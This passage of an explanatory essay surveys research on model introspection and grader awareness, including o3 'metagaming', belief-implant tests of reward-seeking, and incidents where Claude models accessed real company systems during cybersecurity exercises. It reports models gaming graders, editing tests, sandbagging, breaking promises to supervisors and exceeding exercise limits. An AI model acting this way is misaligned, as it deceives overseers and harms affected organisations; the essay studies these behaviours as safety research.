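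These models learned to make the predictions by training on their own outputs, but some of the information seems to come from their internal states. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out the answer it would give, and then the answer's second letter, within a single forward pass. This wouldn't require a self-model, just as you can find out what a calculator would display by pressing its keys, without the calculator containing a description of itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue similarly in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that, although a model simulating its own forward pass has access that outsiders lack, introspection in a strong sense also requires it to represent facts about its own internal states.

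*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model might predict its own answers better simply because they suit the way it learns. Two models may differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. Having each model predict the other's answers shows that neither is just better at the task, but doesn't fully answer this objection. The experiment with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o had no examples of its new answers to learn from.

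If models predict their own behavior by simulating it, they should struggle with answers too long to work out in one pass. Consistent with this, Binder and colleagues couldn't train models to predict the length of their responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5%.

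Later tests have given conflicting results:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model learned to judge claims about the other just as well as the other did.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared explanations of a model's behaviour. A model's own explanations helped others to predict it more than explanations by different models did, even when those models were stronger.
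- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, but that success at this doesn't carry over easily from one task to another.

### Predicting how they will behave

Whether a model can predict that it will lie or misuse a tool matters more for safety than whether it can predict a letter. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations of behaviours including lying under pressure, reward hacking and giving in to users. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general".

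They scored the predictions by correlation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Removing the model from the question didn't make the predictions worse. When the models had the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did, scoring 0.35. Reading the record of its past behaviour raised a model's score to 0.19, but a separate model reading the same record scored 0.28.

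The models did have distinctive behaviour to report. In some evaluations, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

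Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models use a theory of how AI assistants behave, which could come from text about AI and from training to act as an assistant. Their results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, because a model may be able to simulate a one-word answer in a single pass but not the many conversations needed to tell how often it would give in.

### Describing what training has changed

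A model can't learn from text about AI that it has a tendency researchers have just given it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, on data that didn't describe the behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* recounts that the models could still state that their code was insecure.

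This knowledge must come from the additional training, but it isn't clear how. The model might detect something about its own current state. Alternatively, training on insecure code might strengthen a general association with insecurity, which would affect both the code the model writes and how it describes itself. The October 2026 review suggests that such descriptions could be learned response patterns rather than products of a self-model.

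Singh and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models reported the weights accurately, although nobody could have guessed them from the questions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored knowledge of the weights during training, in which case the models could report them without observing their own decisions.

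Developers could also train a model directly on records of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that this can improve its predictions about that particular behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour. The model then partly describes how it behaved before the training.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct test of access to internal states is to change them and ask the model what it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Claude models. Lindsey found the activation pattern for a concept, such as dust, by taking a model's activations when asked about that word and subtracting its average activations when asked about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

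A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the released models reported an inserted thought in 100 trials. The patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

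Success depended heavily on the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another experiment tested whether models can tell their own outputs from words someone else inserted. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as though the model had written it. When asked, Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its judgement of whether it had produced the word therefore depended on its internal states as well as on the text. The drone networks needed an extra input indicating overrides, but a language model can apparently get some of this information from its own earlier activations.

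In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the concept-insertion experiment with large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. When they guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things.

Singh and colleagues argue that a model might be detecting anything unusual, not specifically changes to its activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported the prompt's influence as a change to their activations, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may be better at making this distinction.

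Even perfect detection wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states as its own. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. This rule would use information about internal states without containing a model of the system.

The ability to detect inserted thoughts seems to depend heavily on the training that follows initial text prediction. Lindsey found that models without this later training reported inserted thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also finds that the ability emerges in later training, and traces it to computations spread across several parts of the network. Removing the activation patterns that make a model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, so ordinary tests may underestimate what models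 can detect.

### Real systems that models called simulated

A language model also represents the environment it acts on, and this representation can be badly wrong. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models in cybersecurity exercises gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The false description could affect the models only as text, alongside the evidence they encountered during the exercise.

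Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures. The models seemed to have acted as they did because they believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment in September because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

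The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the exercise, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system, but in context it usually interpreted the same evidence as part of the simulation or did not address whether the system was real.

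Anthropic also edited the record of the exercise and had Mythos 5 continue from there. At one point in the record, stronger evidence that the system was real made the model much more likely to write that the system might be real (88% of continuations, up from about 11%), but it still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time, as often as before. When Anthropic stated outright in the record that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A sincere belief that nothing was real therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

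Anthropic looked for such a belief in the model's activations, using a tool that translates them into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false translations. Even if the translations are accurate, they don't show that the model used this information to choose its actions.

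An unreleased research model did more to find out whether the system it was in was real. It ran tests on the internet it could reach, but concluded that it was in a complete replica. It interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while separate copies of the model interpreted 66% of the same observations that way. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in 5.5% of continuations, but it stopped every time if its reasoning began with a statement that the system was real.

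Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic questioned it at various points during the exercise, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's systems. More evidence that the company was real made little difference to its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of continuations in which it engaged with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

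## Do language models represent the process that grades them?

The Claude models in those exercises were forming a picture of their surroundings. In training, a model's surroundings include its grader, which is the program, person or other model that scores its output. A model could also hold information about the grader and use it to decide what to write.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) looked for an extreme sign that language models represent the process that grades them. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the task, starting with flattery. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that computed their reward, and the models did so only very rarely. Those few cases show that a model of that time could recognise such code and change it. But the researchers had deliberately rewarded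 gaming in the earlier tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary training. It also can't detect a model that leaves the code alone but chooses its answers to suit the code.

### Reasoning about grading during training

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of a model that later became o3. Like other reasoning models, it writes out its thinking before it answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training, from a period of reinforcement learning that came before safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. As the reinforcement learning went on, the model wrote more about how something might score or monitor its work.

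Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this "metagaming", a term from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a character's action. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. In one test, a model that had to decide whether to falsify a log speculated that a language model might score how believable its answer was. It called the scorer both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". This was metagaming even though the model had no settled view of whether it was in evaluation or training. A model can also metagame and be wrong, for instance by recognising a test of its honesty but concluding that the test rewards obedience.

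Some of the tests put the model in situations where it might lie, cheat or hide its abilities. On these, the share of responses in which it remarked that the situation looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't just making the remark everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

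Metagaming also rose in the log test, where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered too. In another test, the model reads a warning in the prompt that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common over training in that test, but not when the researchers changed the prompt so that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

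Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training. Later, the model often used them for something judging it from outside the scenario. It also increasingly searched the files it could access for a grader that it assumed was there.

### What written reasoning leaves open

More reasoning about graders didn't reliably go with better or worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its wish for power, it considered more and more theories about what was being rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. OpenAI also compared the last checkpoint before safety training with the o3 that it released:

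| Test | Metagaming, before and after safety training | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Its written reasoning isn't enough to tell which is true, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to do so.

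Metagaming is rare in everyday use, at least in what models write. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to the public.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to the concept of metagaming. Someone who sets a task may want the model to think about what counts as a good answer, or may regard that as outside the task, and the prompt could be the same in either case. The model has to guess what the prompt's author intended, and that guessing could itself count as metagaming. Schoen agrees that the concept needs a tighter definition but thinks some cases are clear, such as when a model decides not to cheat on an ordinary test of ability because a monitor might be watching, though the task never mentioned one.

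The reasoning is hard to interpret, as a toy test shows. The user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint wrote that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4". Schoen reports that the late checkpoint followed hints like this more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3, and that it sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned. But the model also reasoned at length about what the author of the prompt wanted. It might have followed the hint to get the reward, or because it took the hint to be the real instruction.

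Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt creates a further problem, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the user and the grader wanted different styles of code, it identified the prompt as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. It could have chosen that style to please a grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

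Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research avoided both problems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. On this definition, a model that earns high scores without representing a grader is not reward-seeking.

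They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides, all consistent with some false claim. The claim might be that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to Python code that builds lists with a comprehension, a compact one-line form, instead of a loop. The model then tends to treat the claim as general knowledge, so prompts don't have to mention it. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model responding to it, because otherwise the model could just copy that response.

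Implanting one belief isn't enough to show that a model is trying to please its grader. A model that starts to write comprehensions may be doing so for the grader, or because it inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started to write comprehensions.

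Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that contain $f$.

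If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap of about 0.

A feature that already appears in nearly every answer can't become much more common, so for most comparisons they convert each rate to log-odds first:

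$$\text{log-odds gap} = \ln \frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln \frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates for the first and second copies. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, while a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70 because it halves how often the alternative appears.

The study has several controls:

- The three features are matters of taste: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code catches errors or stops when one occurs. A model therefore can't prefer one because it is correct.
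- The grader's opponents are users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law has no natural connection to the model's situation, so it serves as a baseline.
- The opponents also compete with one another, which shows whether a model has become more responsive to everyone's preferences or only to the grader's.
- Each side of a conflict gets 4,600 documents with almost the same total length, about 10 million tokens.

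### Models with known preferences

To test the measure on models whose preferences were already known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

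The measure did less well on the version trained to please users, whose average gap slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that the training to please users had been the least effective. Both explanations are plausible, but the result is a reason not to trust the exact size of a single gap. A change in the gap between two versions of one model is better evidence, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions.

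They then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. For comprehensions in short Python problems, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b came to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

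*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, explains that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about what is rewarded. The invented documents never mention editing tests, so learning only that trick would not have led the model to change its quotation marks. The larger gap suggests that training on one kind of cheating had made the model more responsive to the grader in general.

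### More training, more influence for the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the period of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint, 144 in all, to cover every pair of parties, every feature and both directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000, to three decimal places, in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to all preferences.

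The growth was clear on the short Python problems, but in a set of tasks that combined code with moral dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17%. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed.

They also tested several other explanations for the trend:

- **The late checkpoint might bring up the documents more often.** It does. Among the longest answers in ten of the task sets, its reasoning mentioned the implanted preferences about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. But the average gap still grew when they counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. This check is limited, because very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.
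- **It might reason for longer.** The gap also grew among answers of similar length.
- **It might have learned the documents better.** When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly.
- **It might find the documents about the grader more believable.** Asked to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for all four parties. Højmark and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since a model's ratings may not match how far it absorbed a claim.

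As a model becomes a better programmer, graders may come to seem more relevant to code than company leaders do, whatever the model is trying to achieve. This possibility is harder to exclude. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing it by comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so. Their results also come from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple tasks.

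### Honesty that depends on the grader

The same method can test something more important than quotation marks. In one task, the model can finish its code only with a restricted tool, and it can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. Højmark and colleagues implanted opposing beliefs about honesty and measured how often the model broke its promise:

| Implanted beliefs | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
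|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set of beliefs barely changed its behaviour. The second set made it much more honest, even though the documents also claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both sets of beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify a report to a regulator, the difference between the two sets of beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

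In one transcript, the late checkpoint restated that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It raised the option of admitting that it couldn't finish, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It concluded that the tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, but the difference between 87% and 9% doesn't depend on how anyone interprets what the model wrote.

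This experiment is much better evidence than written reasoning that a model represents its grader. The late checkpoint acted as though the false documents were true, so it was using information about a grader and could be wrong about it. These are two of the signs of representation that researchers look for. The experiment doesn't show where in the network the information is, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change.

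Nobody could have predicted the difference between the checkpoints from the formalism. The same description fits both. Yet beliefs about the grader had little effect on whether the early checkpoint kept its promise and a very large effect on whether the late one did. The late checkpoint could take the grader into account even though the formalism places the grader outside the agent, and researchers discovered this by changing its beliefs and measuring what it did. (It only did what it thought the grader wanted and didn't interfere with its reward, so the result doesn't meet the conditions Turner set for refuting his prediction.)

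The method can't show whether a model wants its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to some later aim, as a schemer would. Schoen thinks researchers can't currently tell which was true of this model. The usual approach would be an honest test like the one Redwood Research describes, but the model reasoned at such length about the purpose of each situation that its answers fitted almost any interpretation. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't follow the odd-and-even hint so openly. Schoen replied that the model had no reason to hide, because nothing in its training up to that point had penalised it for looking misaligned.

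### Grader awareness in system cards

Developers also look inside their networks for signs that a model represents the process that grades it, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's unspoken awareness of graders during training.

According to Højmark and colleagues, the May card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the network's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

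The June card for Claude Fable 5 contains stronger evidence. Probes could distinguish environments with easily exploited graders from those with graders that were harder to exploit, and this distinction became clearer over training. When Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which is evidence that the model uses this information. Lower reward alone would be weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network can lower its score.

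Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the Fable 5 card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The awareness didn't change the code, but it affected how the model presented its work. For example, the model added hedges or drew attention to its own openness. The 24% comes only from the riskiest environments, so it isn't comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8.

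OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which OpenAI detects by having another model read Astra's reasoning. A critic of the card notes that in half of its attempts at one contrived test, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Reading a model's reasoning can miss unwritten awareness, which Anthropic looks for in activations. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

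### Fixed habits or flexible pursuit of reward

If models are so focused on satisfying graders, their usefulness is puzzling. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that the evaluation group METR had tested with its standard software. Yet nostalgebraist uses Sol almost every day to write and discuss software, and can't recall seeing it cheat. A model that tried to maximise a score in every situation would waste much of its time looking for graders that don't exist.

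To explain this, nostalgebraist distinguishes two things that training might produce. A "reward-instilled reflex" is a habit that earned reward in training and continues whatever the circumstances. "Flexible reward-pursuit" adapts when the model learns something new about what will be rewarded. A model with the reflex might begin every session with a command that used to expose a flaw in its training environment, and keep trying it on computers where it can't work. A flexible model would look for a flaw in the computer it was using.

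nostalgebraist sees only reflexes in how models behave in ordinary use. Claude Fable 5, for example, has distinctive stylistic habits that may have developed because a model that judged its writing scored them highly. If you tell Fable that these habits annoy you, it can agree, explain exactly why they don't work on you, and then keep using them. A model that was flexibly trying to please its reader, or even to please a judge that took the reader's reaction into account, would stop.

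nostalgebraist accepts that flexible pursuit sometimes happens, with models adapting to what they believe a grader wants, and cites the study by Højmark and colleagues. But nostalgebraist suggests that models do this mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a clear goal and a score at the end, much as students who game exams may not do the same later at work. When nostalgebraist had Claude models improve something using a numerical score, they fixated on the number and found useless ways to raise it. When the prompt instead included the scoring criteria as a guide to what was wanted, they used better judgement. nostalgebraist describes these results as anecdotal.

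Schoen replied that the view was "empirically wrong" and that evidence against it was accumulating across models. He made three main points:

- nostalgebraist gives too much weight to personal experience. Other people regularly see models exploit loopholes in everyday coding, and nobody claims that they do it all the time.
- The study by Højmark and colleagues was designed to show rigorously that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.
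- It isn't mysterious that models are good at open-ended work such as software design. Developers probably train them on it too, using other models as graders with criteria that models also write.

When nostalgebraist pointed out that the essay already accepted the second point, Schoen answered that this left a much weaker and more reasonable claim, that flexible pursuit of reward depends on context and is probably less common in everyday use. Højmark and colleagues take a similar view, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The remaining disagreement is about how far it extends, and the possible answers make different predictions:

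| What training has produced | If beliefs about the grader change in a task that looks graded | If they change in a task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only fixed habits | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour stays the same |
| Flexible pursuit when a task looks graded | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays about the same |
| Flexible pursuit everywhere | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |

The results for the late o3 checkpoint rule out the first row for that model. To choose between the other two rows, researchers could give models with implanted beliefs the same programming job in two forms, once with tests and a score and once as a message from a colleague, and compare the gaps. They would need to keep the amount of human contact equal in both. One commenter observed that graded tasks also tend to be long and done by the model alone, while people using a coding assistant often correct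 it every few minutes, so supervision might explain the difference.

The existing data don't fit the second row neatly. The grader's influence grew very clearly on the short Python problems, which are plain requests to write a function, with no score or visible tests. It grew less consistently on programming exercises from a public benchmark, which seem more like graded work. But a model may recognise even a plain request as a typical test question. The checkpoints also had no safety training, whereas nostalgebraist's experience is with finished products.
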